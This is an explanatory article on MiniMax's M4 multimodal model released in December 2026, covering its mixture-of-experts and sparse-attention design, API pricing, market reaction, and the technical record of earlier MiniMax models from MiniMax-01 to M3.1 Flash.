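# MiniMax M4, the 2.74-trillion-parameter multimodal model released in December 2026

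## What MiniMax released, and the terms needed to judge it

MiniMax M4 is a large language model from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company whose shares trade in Hong Kong. It takes text, images and video as input and writes text. The company released it on the evening of 3 December 2026. According to the launch announcement, *MiniMax M4: The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints*, M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 66 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Its context window, the number of tokens it can process at once, is one million. MiniMax called M4 the most intelligent model it had trained and placed it at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks it had observed. The best closed models from abroad remained ahead, according to *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), a report on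 财新网, the website of the business magazine Caixin.

At release, users could access M4 on MiniMax's own servers through MiniMax Code, its coding agent, or through its API, the interface by which other software sends requests to the model. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a summary on the forum of Korean PyTorch users, also mentions a subscription named M Plan and the marketplace OpenRouter, which passes requests on to MiniMax. The public repository held a technical report and a notice that the weights (the parameters as files that anyone can download and run) would follow. It had no licence. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported that MiniMax wants to test the model's safety first, both itself and through outside evaluators, and hopes to be ready to publish the weights within weeks. For now, the testing firm Artificial Analysis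 lists M4 as a proprietary model.

Yan Junjie founded MiniMax and runs it. The company went public in January 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *MiniMax Shares Soar 42% as Its M4 Model Runs on Huawei Chips*. It makes more than language models. 钛媒体's opinion piece *MiniMax不是慕容复* names two established consumer products: Hailuo AI, which generates video, and a character-chat app called Xingye in China and Talkie abroad. MiniMax also makes speech models and a video model, H3. Users downloaded H3's open weights more than 200 million times in four months, according to 伊 (2026) in *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*. 财新网 put the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $117 million, more than in all of 2025. At an event for business partners, Yan said M4 was probably the best model in China at the moment, but that the company had rated it only 50 points internally.

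### How a model reads a document and answers

Suppose a user gives M4 the 75-page specification of a payroll program and asks which rule covers overtime on public holidays. Software first splits the text into tokens. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M1 40k Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages in 12-point type, so the specification is about 50,000 tokens long, a twentieth of what M4 can process at once.

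Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that change it. The parameters determine what each layer does to the list, and they stay the same for every user and document. The model turns the last token's final list into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

Attention is the step within a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. M4 has 68 layers with such a step. From each token's list the layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To process the word "holidays" in the user's question, the layer multiplies its query *q* with the key *k* of every earlier token, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and sums the values *v* in those proportions:

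weight of token *i* = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

output = Σᵢ (weight of token *i*) × *v*ᵢ

Here *d* is the length of a key. If the specification has a paragraph about public holidays on page 52, its keys should match the query well, so its weights are large and its values dominate the sum. Full attention includes every earlier token in this sum. M4 uses sparse attention, which includes only a selected part of them.

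The keys and values of the specification do not depend on later text, so the system can compute them once and store them in what is called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process all 75 pages again for every word of its answer.

The work falls into two phases that strain a chip in different ways. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once and fills the KV cache. The chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel, so its speed at arithmetic sets the pace. With full attention the number of query–key pairs grows with the square of the length: about 1.25 billion for the 50,000 tokens of the specification, and 500 billion for a million tokens, which is 400 times the work for 20 times the text. (Each layer repeats this for each of its parallel attention units, or heads.)

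In decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip fetches the active parameters and the relevant part of the KV cache from memory. It does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so memory speed usually matters more than computing power. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* reports an output speed of 146 tokens per second through the API, so a 300-token answer about overtime takes about two seconds to write. But M4 first writes out its reasoning, also token by token, and Artificial Analysis measured almost 57 seconds before the answer began.

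The KV cache normally sits alongside the model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and scarce memory attached to an AI chip. Each user brings a different document and needs a separate cache, so the space left in HBM limits how many people one chip can serve at once. MiniMax describes HBM capacity as a primary constraint on its research, given the limited supply in China. To ease this constraint in M4, it moves most of the cache to solid-state drives, which are slower but far more plentiful.

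M4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Each token therefore uses 66 billion parameters, but the machines that run M4 must still keep all 2.74 trillion available.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of data. In RL, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program. A checker scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. MiniMax used 20% as much compute for M4's RL as for its pre-training.

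### Prices, and the cost of an agent session

API customers pay by the token, at three rates. 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*, reported both price lists:

| Per million tokens | In China | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 yuan | $0.80 |
| Output | 20 yuan | $3.10 |
| Cached input | 0.3 yuan | $0.05 |

TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, lists the foreign rates as flat across the whole context window. Output costs about four times as much as input, which fits the way a chip processes input tokens in bulk but produces output tokens one at a time. Cached input is text that MiniMax's servers have already processed and whose keys and values they still hold, so they can skip prefill for it. Customers abroad pay a sixteenth of the normal input price for cached input.

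That third rate matters most for agents. An agent is a model working in a loop. It writes a command, software runs it, and the result goes back to the model along with everything that came before, so nearly all of the input at each step has been sent before. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka reports that MiniMax, writing about an earlier model, valued this kind of caching for coding agents because many of their runs reuse the same code and tool history.

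Suppose the user now asks M4 to write the payroll program. The session starts with the 50,000-token specification and takes 50 steps. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens and receives 1,000 tokens of results, so the history grows by 2,000. Over the whole session the model takes in 4.95 million tokens, but only 148,000 of them are new, counting the specification once and 2,000 tokens for each of the 49 later steps.

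| | Tokens | Abroad | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 148,000 | $0.118 | 0.74 yuan |
| Cached input | 4,802,000 | $0.240 | 1.44 yuan |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.155 | 1.00 yuan |
| Total | 5,000,000 | $0.51 | 3.18 yuan |

At the full input price, the same session would cost about $4.12, eight times as much. The saving lasts only as long as the servers keep the cache. If they drop it just before the final step, that step costs 11 cents more, which adds a fifth to the original bill.

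The payroll session's ratio of output to input tokens, 1.01%, is realistic. When Artificial Analysis ran M4 through its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, the model took in 13.9 billion tokens and wrote 143 million, a ratio of 1.03%. The tasks in the index were larger and cost an average of $1.74 each.

### The share price

MiniMax's shares rose more than 19% on 3 December and closed at HK$132.6, which valued the company at HK$46.74 billion, 刘 reported. *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*, an article on the site of the Securities Times (证券时报), credited the launch of M4 with the gains of both 3 and 4 December. But M4 was released on the evening of 3 December, after the market had closed, so investors had not seen the published results when they traded that day. 第一财经's closing report, *港股收盘丨恒指跌0.56% MINIMAX涨超19%* (2026), had already recorded the 19% rise at 16:11.

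Some may have guessed that a model was coming. Market headlines beside the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) story on the launch, *AI丨MiniMax推新模型M4 算力約束下充分利用國產晶片*, attributed the afternoon jump to a social media post that had set off speculation about a new model. 每日经济新闻's *港股缩量回调恒指跌0.56% 医药黄金成避风港 AI概念股MiniMax大涨19%引资金追捧* (2026), written before the launch became news, listed three other explanations: Yan's statement that MiniMax would move faster to Huawei and Alibaba chips, a government plan that promoted trade in AI services, and the company's coming entry into the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index.

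The next day's trading came after the release, but it is also poor evidence about M4. The shares climbed by nearly 48% in the morning and closed 17% up, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026). The change to the index took effect after that close, and funds that track an index have to buy the stocks that enter it, regardless of how good a company's model is. The stock was also rising from a very low base, having fallen from a peak of HK$1,330 in March to HK$87.40 by 25 November, according to 证券时报.

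### Who produced the evidence on M4

Most of the technical evidence comes from MiniMax. The company published a description of M4's design that lets anyone calculate how much memory and arithmetic the model needs. It also ran the controlled comparisons of M4's attention with that of its predecessor, M3, the throughput measurements on Chinese chips, and the evaluation behind its table of 30 benchmarks. Its technical report, *Scaling Model Intelligence Under Compute Constraints*, is 78 pages long. A day after the launch, MiniMax published *Forge V2.0* (2026), an engineering account of the RL system. On safety, the public has only the company's statements about M4 and its promise of evaluations that are not yet finished.

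Some of the company's figures come from more than one source. MiniMax compares the speed of M4 on a Huawei chip with that of a rival model, Kimi K3.1, on Nvidia's GB300. It supplied the M4 number itself and took the Kimi number from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. 证券时报 attributed the M4 number to SemiAnalysis as well, which would make it an outside measurement, but MiniMax cites the firm only for the Kimi data. *MiniMax M4 출시* also notes that one of the company's own models, M3.1 Flash, graded two of the finance tests in the benchmark table.

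Less evidence comes from outside MiniMax. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests through the API. Reporters at the technology site ifanr had M4 build 3D scenes in code, prepare business slides and retouch photographs in bulk. mochongyu (2026) published the results in *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* at 23:43 on the night of the launch, which left little time for more than a first impression. MiniMax's earlier models have a longer public record, and some have open weights. So far, outsiders can use M4 only through the company's servers, so they cannot yet check its parameter count or measure its speed on their own chips.

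## The record of earlier models, from MiniMax-01 to M3.1 Flash

The line of models that leads to M4 starts with MiniMax-01, released in January 2025. The company released its first text model, abab1, in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, as 范 recalls in *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (2026). But much more material is available on the models from MiniMax-01 onward, including public weights and several long technical papers. In the table, B stands for billion.

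| Model | Release | Parameters, total / active | Context (tokens) | Input | Attention | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 456B / 45.9B | 1 million (up to 4 million in use) | Text; one version also images | Linear in 70 layers, full in 10 | MiniMax's own, royalty-free |
| M1 | June 2025 | 456B / 45.9B | 1 million | Text | Same as MiniMax-01 | Apache 2.0 |
| M2, M2.5, M2.7 | Autumn 2025, February and March 2026 | 229.9B / 9.8B | 192,000 | Text | Full in all 62 layers | M2.7: commercial use only with permission |
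| M3 | 1 June 2026 | 428B / 23B | 1 million | Text, images, video | Block-sparse in 57 of 60 layers | Free for non-commercial use, conditions for businesses |
| M3.1 Flash | 19 October 2026 | 428B / 23B | 1 million | Text, images, video | Sparser than M3 | Weights public since 23 October |
| M4 | 3 December 2026 | 2,740B / 66B | 1 million | Text, images, video | Sparse in all 68 layers | None at release |

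The models did not grow steadily. M2 had half as many parameters as MiniMax-01 and about a fifth as many active ones. M4 has 6.4 times as many parameters as M3, which came out six months earlier, but only 2.9 times as many active ones. The share of parameters active for each token fell from 10% in MiniMax-01 to 2.4% in M4.

The licences also changed. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists M1 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. MiniMax required prior written permission for any commercial use of M2.7, according to the licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*. M3's licence falls between the two. Businesses may use the model if they notify MiniMax and display the words "Built with MiniMax M3", but they need the company's authorization if their products bring in more than $20 million a year. The promise to publish M4's weights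 therefore does not settle what businesses may do with them.

### How linear attention avoids a growing cache

MiniMax wanted MiniMax-01 to match the leading commercial models while offering a context window about ten times as long. It also wanted the model to process a million tokens on a single machine with eight chips and 640 GB of memory, so it limited the model to 500 billion parameters. Full attention made long contexts difficult because its computation grows with the square of the text's length and its KV cache grows with every token. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the model's technical paper, describes how the company replaced full attention in seven of every eight layers.

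Because full attention puts each product *q*·*k* of a query and a key through an exponential function, it needs every earlier key *k* and value *v* again for each new token. Linear attention leaves out the exponential. The sum over all earlier tokens can then be rearranged:

Σᵢ (*q*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢᵀ = *q*ᵀ (Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ) = *q*ᵀ*S*

The part in brackets, *S*, does not depend on the query. It is a square table of numbers, to which the model adds one product per token:

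*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

After adding a token's key and value to *S*, the model can delete them. In MiniMax-01, each key and value has 128 numbers, so each head's table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is.

The drawback is that all tokens share the same table. When the model multiplies *S* by the query for "holidays" to retrieve the paragraph about public holidays on page 52 of the 50,000-token payroll specification, it gets the right value plus a portion of every other value whose key partly resembles the query. This overlap is unavoidable because at most 128 keys of length 128 can be at right angles to one another, and the specification has 50,000. In full attention, the exponential suppresses partial matches. If the right key scores 10 and a wrong one scores 5, full attention gives the right one 148 times as much weight, while linear attention gives it only twice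 as much.

Linear attention was also slow to train, because the running sum advances one token at a time while chips are fastest when they process many tokens at once. Lightning attention, the version MiniMax used, cuts the text into blocks. Within a block, it multiplies queries with keys directly and in parallel, and it uses the table *S* only for earlier blocks. The total work still grows in proportion to the text's length.

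MiniMax tested the idea on models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens. Models with only lightning attention did about as well as those with full attention on most tests, but worse on "needle in a haystack", in which testers hide a piece of information in a long text and ask the model for it. *MiniMax-01* concludes that purely linear models are unsuitable as large language models. When the researchers put full attention back into every eighth layer, the models retrieved information better than those with full attention throughout. The researchers also compared this hybrid with versions whose other layers read only a window of recent tokens. At 3 billion parameters, the lightning hybrid scored 98.0 on the needle test, while the window versions scored between 40.9 and 57.9.

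The paper says the hybrid outperforms full attention because *S* carries more numbers from one token to the next than full attention's running output does. This comparison is odd because it leaves out the KV cache, which is much larger than either and which full attention rereads at every step. The measured result does not depend on this explanation, though. In a larger experiment, with 28 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the hybrid also did better on six of eight benchmarks.

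Each of MiniMax-01's ten full-attention layers stores eight sets of keys and values, so for the payroll specification they hold about 1.02 billion numbers in memory. The tables in the 70 linear layers add a constant 73 million. Full attention in all 80 layers would need 8.2 billion, more than seven times the combined total.

M1 used the same design. MiniMax trained the model on 7.5 trillion more tokens and then used RL to teach it to reason at length before answering. Long reasoning made efficient attention more valuable. The company calculated in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that M1 needed a quarter of the arithmetic of DeepSeek R1, a competing reasoning model, to write 100,000 tokens. The RL run used CISPO, an algorithm that the company introduced with M1, and took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, which cost $534,700 to rent.

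But the run also exposed a mismatch between two programs used in RL. One generates the model's attempts and the other computes how to adjust the parameters, and both should assign the same probability to each token. In M1 they disagreed enough to keep the scores from rising. Engineers traced most of the error to the output layer and fixed it by computing that layer with more precise numbers, which raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99. They had not seen the problem in smaller models with full attention, but those models also lacked experts, so the comparison does not show that linear attention was the cause.

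In published tests, M1 showed little sign of trouble recalling details from long texts. It scored 73.4 at 128,000 tokens on OpenAI-MRCR, which tests whether a model can tell apart similar items scattered through a long text. The latest version of DeepSeek R1 scored 51.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.8. M1 was weaker at competition mathematics, scoring 76.9 on AIME 2025 compared with 87.5 for DeepSeek R1.

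### Why M2 went back to full attention

Four months later MiniMax gave up the hybrid design. M2 used full attention in every layer, and its context window shrank to 192,000 tokens. Because so many people asked why, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, gave three kinds of reasons in a post titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The most important was quality. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it showed clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts from different places. Tests that only require finding one hidden sentence do not measure this. A multi-hop question about the payroll specification, for example, might need the overtime rule on page 52, a definition on page 30 and a list of holidays on page 9.

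The company then developed proxy measures for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun did not trust the result, because nobody had checked whether the measures still predicted real performance at an even larger scale, or whether other weaknesses remained. Harder tasks also need far more computing power before a difference between two designs can be distinguished from chance. Sun called this ironic, since efficient attention is meant to save computing power.

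Sun's last reason was software. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens. In practice, many linear designs were slowed by memory access, even in training. They were also more sensitive to rounding, which made it harder to store *S* in a compact form. They did not yet work well with input caching or speculative decoding, two common ways of saving money. In speculative decoding, a quick draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together.

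Caching is one example of the difficulty. A KV cache keeps a separate entry for each token, so if two users send the same 30,000 tokens followed by different questions, the server can reuse the entries for those tokens. The table *S* has no separate entries, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy. Cache misses are a particular problem for agents.

How strong is the published evidence for these reasons? For the decisive one, the lightning hybrid's weakness in multi-hop reasoning, MiniMax gave a description but no scores. It did publish scores for a different hybrid, which it tried while developing M2. In that design some layers used a sliding window, so that each token read only the tokens shortly before it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares it with full attention at M2's scale:

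| Test after pre-training | Full attention | With sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translation learned from the input | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The sliding-window version did about as well on the short tests but much worse on the long ones. Results were more mixed after further training on example answers. The sliding-window version fell from 54.7 to 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but did better on some shorter agent tasks.

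Sun attributed the failure to certain attention heads that learn early in pre-training to retrieve information from far back in the text. MiniMax added the windows later, by continuing to train an existing model, and by then the heads' behavior was hard to change. The table is therefore good evidence against converting a finished model to sliding windows, but much weaker evidence about lightning attention or about models trained with restricted attention from the start.

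Sun still expected the benefits of efficient attention to emerge as texts grew longer and chips improved more slowly, and asked for better long-context data, evaluation and software in the meantime.

M2.5 and M2.7 kept M2's basic design, and MiniMax focused on post-training. For this it built Forge, an RL system for agents, and it later used Forge's second version for M4. M2.7 could also investigate failed training runs on MiniMax's own machines and modify the software around itself. This was an early form of the way M4's predecessors later helped develop M4.

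### M3 and the move to block-sparse attention

M3 changed the attention mechanism again, to MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), which divides the earlier tokens into blocks, picks a few blocks for each query and applies ordinary attention to those. MiniMax explained in its launch post that it wanted agents to handle more complex tasks, which required longer contexts, and that the quadratic growth of full attention's compute made long contexts difficult.

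This avoids several of the problems Sun had described. MSA keeps every token's keys and values, so it doesn't blend them as linear attention does, and a server can reuse them for the next request. It can also select any block that seems relevant, even from the distant text that a sliding window always discards. But it can still pick the wrong blocks, and because it stores everything, the cache still grows with the text. M3 did less arithmetic and read less from memory, but the shortage of fast memory remained, and M4's designers had to deal with it.

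According to the launch post, M3 needed a twentieth of its predecessor's computing power per token at a million tokens of context, a length M2 did not support because its window ended at 192,000 tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in a model with 109 billion parameters, MSA matched full attention on most benchmarks but trailed it in long-context retrieval. MiniMax had drawn a similar conclusion about its first hybrid from small models, and problems had appeared only at a larger scale. M3 is about four times as large as the model in the MSA experiment, and M4 is 25 times as large.

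### M3's launch scores and its later standing

MiniMax presented M3 as a frontier model. It reported that M3 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software repair, and close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It also reported that M3 had the top score on Claw-Eval, a test of autonomous agents. In one demonstration, M3 worked for about 24 hours on a program for multiplying matrices on an Nvidia chip. It submitted 147 versions, of which the 145th was the best, and made the program 9.4 times faster.

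The notes below the launch post give reasons to be cautious about M3's scores. MiniMax ran many of the tests on its own machines. SVG-Bench, on which M3 beat Opus 4.7, is the company's own benchmark. M2.7 graded the answers for BankerToolBench, a finance test. In two mathematics olympiads, M3 could refine its solutions over up to ten rounds, while closed models' scores were averages over separate attempts. Some of these choices could have helped M3, though they don't make the scores false.

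Artificial Analysis later scored M3 at 19 and M4 at 47 on its Intelligence Index, as IT之家 reported in *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, M3 scored 2% and M4 scored 56%.

These numbers do not directly contradict the launch scores, because the tests had changed. MiniMax used Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June, but by late October Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed that version among its legacy tests and used a newer one in the index. A model that did well on an easier test can score low on a harder one. Still, the newer tests show how little M3 could do on the kind of long technical tasks its launch had emphasised.

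M3's standing had already slipped before those results. In September, three months after the launch, 范 wrote that MiniMax's main attraction was price rather than model quality. The best Chinese models on the Intelligence Index at that time came from Zhipu, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba. Some users did value M3's open weights, including the Saudi company HUMAIN, which trained an Arabic language model on top of M3. But in a review of M4, *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (2026), 橘AI called the M3 period MiniMax's darkest moment.

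### Yan's account of the recovery

凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026) reports a talk Yan gave to business partners on 6 December 2026, three days after M4's release, about how the company got from M3 to M4. Yan said that only one department had worked on language models while MiniMax was developing M3, and that the company then decided everyone should. According to Yan, everyone had spent the previous five months on one goal, advancing the frontier of intelligence. Over the previous year MiniMax had also rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure, including its computing clusters, storage and sandboxes (closed environments in which agents run code).

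The article says that M3 was a setback and that this led Yan to narrow the company's aims. The word "setback" comes from the reporter's paraphrase. Yan's quoted remarks are about how the company organised itself, though they imply that it had put too little effort into M3.

Yan, the founder, gave this account of a success to partners in the week of the launch, and it is probably tidier than the events were. MiniMax released its video model H3 on 31 July, during the five months when the whole company supposedly had a single goal. Yan did not explain what the 80% figure counts as infrastructure or as rebuilt. Yan also said that work on M4's design had begun a year earlier, around December 2025. That was half a year before M3 came out, so M3's poor reception cannot have prompted the start of M4, though it may well have changed how many people worked on it. MiniMax also needed longer to scale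 up than the six months between the two releases suggest.

Between M3 and M4, MiniMax changed the number of parameters, the attention mechanism, the amount of RL, the infrastructure and the organisation. Any of these could account for a large part of M4's 28-point gain over M3, so we can't tell from the sequence of events what caused it, even if every detail is right.

According to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026), M3.1 Flash has the same number of total and active parameters as M3. Yet MiniMax announced a generational leap in coding, agent tasks and computer use, with output almost three times as fast and a 70% lower cost for agent tasks. The company attributed the efficiency to "more aggressive sparsity". An early version had already processed more than 200 trillion tokens under the name Space Bunny, without users knowing whose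 model it was.

If the leap is real, MiniMax had found ways to improve its models without making them larger, and some of M4's gain may come from the same methods. It is hard to tell how much, because the company also changed its tests. M3 scored 70.06% on OSWorld-Verified, which measures how well a model operates a computer, while M3.1 Flash scored 61.7 on the newer OSWorld V2.

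## What the parameter counts and layout imply

M4 has 2.3 trillion more parameters than M3, and nearly all of them are in its experts. According to *MiniMax M4 출시*, which summarises the technical report, the first four of M4's 68 layers send every token through the same ordinary network. Each of the other 64 layers has one shared expert that processes every token, plus 384 experts from which the router picks four for each text token.

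### How a layer chooses experts

When a token such as "holidays" leaves the attention step, it is a list of 7,168 numbers, *x*. The router holds another list of the same length, *r*ₑ, for each expert *e*. In a common version of the design, it multiplies the two lists and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

*s*ₑ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*·*r*ₑ))

The layer keeps the four experts with the highest scores and ignores the other 380. Suppose the four scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 2.0, gives weights *g*ₑ of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Each chosen expert turns *x* into a new list of 7,168 numbers, *E*ₑ(*x*), and the layer adds these in proportion to their weights, along with the shared expert's output and the original list:

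output = *x* + *E*shared(*x*) + Σ *g*ₑ *E*ₑ(*x*), summed over the four chosen experts

The next layer has its own router, which selects again from that layer's own experts. With 384 experts, each layer has about 892 million possible sets of four. M3 also picks four per layer, but from only 128 experts, so it has 10.7 million.

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more, while others learn little and waste memory. This imbalance also slows the hardware. If 9,600 tokens pass through a layer of M4 together, each expert should get 100 on average. If one gets 300, its chip takes about three times as long as planned, and the other chips have to wait for it.

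One common remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = α × *N* × Σₑ *f*ₑ*p*ₑ

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ₑ is the share of assignments that expert *e* receives, *p*ₑ is its average share of the router's scores, and α sets the penalty's strength. If the load is even across 384 experts, the part after α equals 1. If the router uses only four experts, it equals 96. However, the penalty can push a token away from the expert that would process it best. Another method gives each expert a bonus that counts when the layer picks the top four but not when it calculates their weights. Training lowers the bonus of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. This method interferes less with the model's main objective than the penalty does.

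### The size of each expert

The two published parameter counts reveal how large M4's experts are. The parameters that a token does not use, 2,740 billion minus 66 billion, belong to the 380 unchosen experts in each of 64 layers:

2,674 billion / (64 × 380) ≈ 110 million parameters per expert

The usual modern expert has three tables of numbers that connect the list of 7,168 numbers to an inner list of a different length. M3 uses this type, according to *MiniMax M3 MXFP4*, olka-fi's description of a compressed version of M3 that this user uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If M4 does too, the inner list has 110 million / (3 × 7,168) ≈ 5,113 numbers. Because the published counts are rounded, the actual length could be anywhere from about 5,102 to 5,124. MiniMax's counts and layout are therefore consistent, since that range includes 5,120, a convenient number for chips because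 it is a multiple of 1,024.

At that width, the 384 experts in each layer add up to about 2,706 billion parameters across the model, almost 99% of the total. A text token uses 28 billion of these. Every text token also uses the same 38 billion parameters in the attention steps, the shared experts, the first four layers and the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers.

The same subtraction for M3 gives about 55 million parameters per expert, if nearly all of its 60 layers have experts. MiniMax therefore reached M4's size mainly by tripling the number of experts per layer and doubling the size of each. Because the router still picks four experts, adding more of them barely increases the computation per token, though enlarging them does. As a result, the share of parameters active for each token, which was 4.3% in M2 and 5.4% in M3, fell to 2.4% in M4.

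### Arithmetic and memory

Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so M4 needs about 2 × 66 billion = 132 billion operations for each token, not counting those that compare queries with keys in attention. Reading the 50,000-token payroll specification takes 6.6 quadrillion of these operations. If M4 used all its parameters for every token, it would need 41.5 times as many.

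Memory depends on the total parameter count. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights take 2.74 terabytes, and at 4 bits they take 1.37. Real files are somewhat larger because they include scaling factors for the compressed numbers and keep sensitive parts at higher precision. M3's 428 billion parameters should take 214 GB at 4 bits and 428 GB at 8, but olka-fi lists 237 and 444 GB. With the same proportional overhead, M4 would take 1.52 terabytes at 4 bits and 2.84 at 8.

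The number of chips needed to hold the model depends on the memory per chip. Nvidia's GB300 has 288 GB of HBM per chip, and Huawei's 950DT has half as much, according to the launch announcement.

| Chip | Memory | Chips needed at 4 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics card with enlarged memory | 48 GB | 32 | 60 |
| Nvidia H800 | 80 GB | 19 | 36 |
| Huawei 950DT | 144 GB | 11 | 20 |
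| Nvidia GB300 | 288 GB | 6 | 10 |

These are minimums, since they leave almost no room for the KV cache or intermediate results. MiniMax wanted MiniMax-01 to fit on one machine with eight 80 GB chips, but M4 would need three such machines even at 4 bits. A user got the 4-bit version of M3 to run on eight of the 48 GB cards, which a hobbyist or a small company might own. M4 would need four times as many, so most people will probably rent access to it even if MiniMax releases the weights as promised.

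### Why MiniMax might want so many idle parameters

The case for high sparsity is that a model can store more knowledge without doing more arithmetic. Parameters that help with protein chemistry are of little use for a question about overtime, so the model can skip them. (Experts rarely divide up the work as neatly as this, but the saving does not depend on neat topics.)

The best-known measurement of this benefit is in Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes small-scale experiments that added experts while holding the number of active parameters constant. Prediction errors fell steadily as experts were added. To reach the same error as a model with 48 times as many experts as it used per token, a model with 8 times as many needed 1.69 times as much training arithmetic, one with 16 times as many needed 1.39 times as much, and one with 32 times as many needed 1.15 times as much. Going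 from 8 to 16, or from 16 to 32, therefore saved about 17% of the arithmetic but roughly doubled the memory needed for the weights.

That tradeoff is harder to justify if memory is scarce. Moonshot stopped at a ratio of 48 total experts to each active one for K2, which uses eight of its 384 experts per layer, because more experts would have made the system harder to run. M4 has the same number of experts but uses four, so its ratio is 96. The experiments do not cover a ratio that high. M4 is also large compared with its competitors. 自由時報's *中國MiniMax推出2.74兆參數M4模型可降低對高頻寬記憶體依賴* (2026) notes that it beat some smaller open-weight models in MiniMax's comparison of chip speeds.

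MiniMax's hardware may explain why it went further. The 950DT has 50% of the GB300's memory but only 13% of its computing power, so it has nearly four times as much memory per unit of computing power. A design that uses less arithmetic and more memory therefore suits it better than Nvidia's chip. HBM is in short supply, but keeping most of the KV cache on solid-state drives leaves more HBM free for weights.

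The benefit of the additional parameters is also uncertain. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) found that adding experts improves a model's memory for facts more than its reasoning. If this holds for models of M4's size, tripling the experts should have helped most with knowledge, and any gains in long coding tasks probably owe more to the larger experts, RL or better data. MiniMax's published experiments on experts do not settle the matter. While developing M2, the company compared coarser and finer divisions of the same parameters, keeping total parameters, active parameters and training tokens constant. Raschka considers the comparison useful because of these controls, but they also prevent it from showing whether a model should activate 2.4% or 5.4% of its parameters.

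### The costs of sparsity in use

A sparse model runs efficiently only if it serves many people at once. In decoding, a chip reads an expert's parameters from memory once and applies them to all the tokens that need that expert in that step. If M4 writes for a single user, it reads 66 billion parameters for one token. Other users' tokens will mostly choose other experts, so at first each new user adds a lot of reading. Only when most experts are in use do further users become cheap. If every expert is equally likely to be chosen, the numbers look like this:

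| Tokens processed together | Routed experts in use | Parameters read | Parameters read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 66 billion | 66 billion |
| 64 | 49% | 1,359 billion | 21 billion |
| 256 | 93% | 2,558 billion | 10 billion |
| 1,024 | Nearly all | 2,744 billion | 2.7 billion |

M4 has three times as many experts as M3 but picks the same number for each token, so it must process three times as many tokens at once for each expert to receive the same number. Serving more users at once also means storing more KV caches, which is another reason M4's designers had to make the cache smaller.

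The experts are also spread over many chips, so data for each token has to move between chips. At 16 bits per number, a token's list of 7,168 numbers takes 14 kilobytes. If all four chosen experts are on other chips, the system sends four copies of the list and receives four lists back, 115 kilobytes in all. Over 64 layers this comes to 7.3 megabytes per token, or 367 GB to read the payroll specification. In decoding, the delay matters more than the volume. At the 146 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, a model that writes one token at a time has about a tenth of a millisecond for each layer, including the time to send data to the experts and receive the results.

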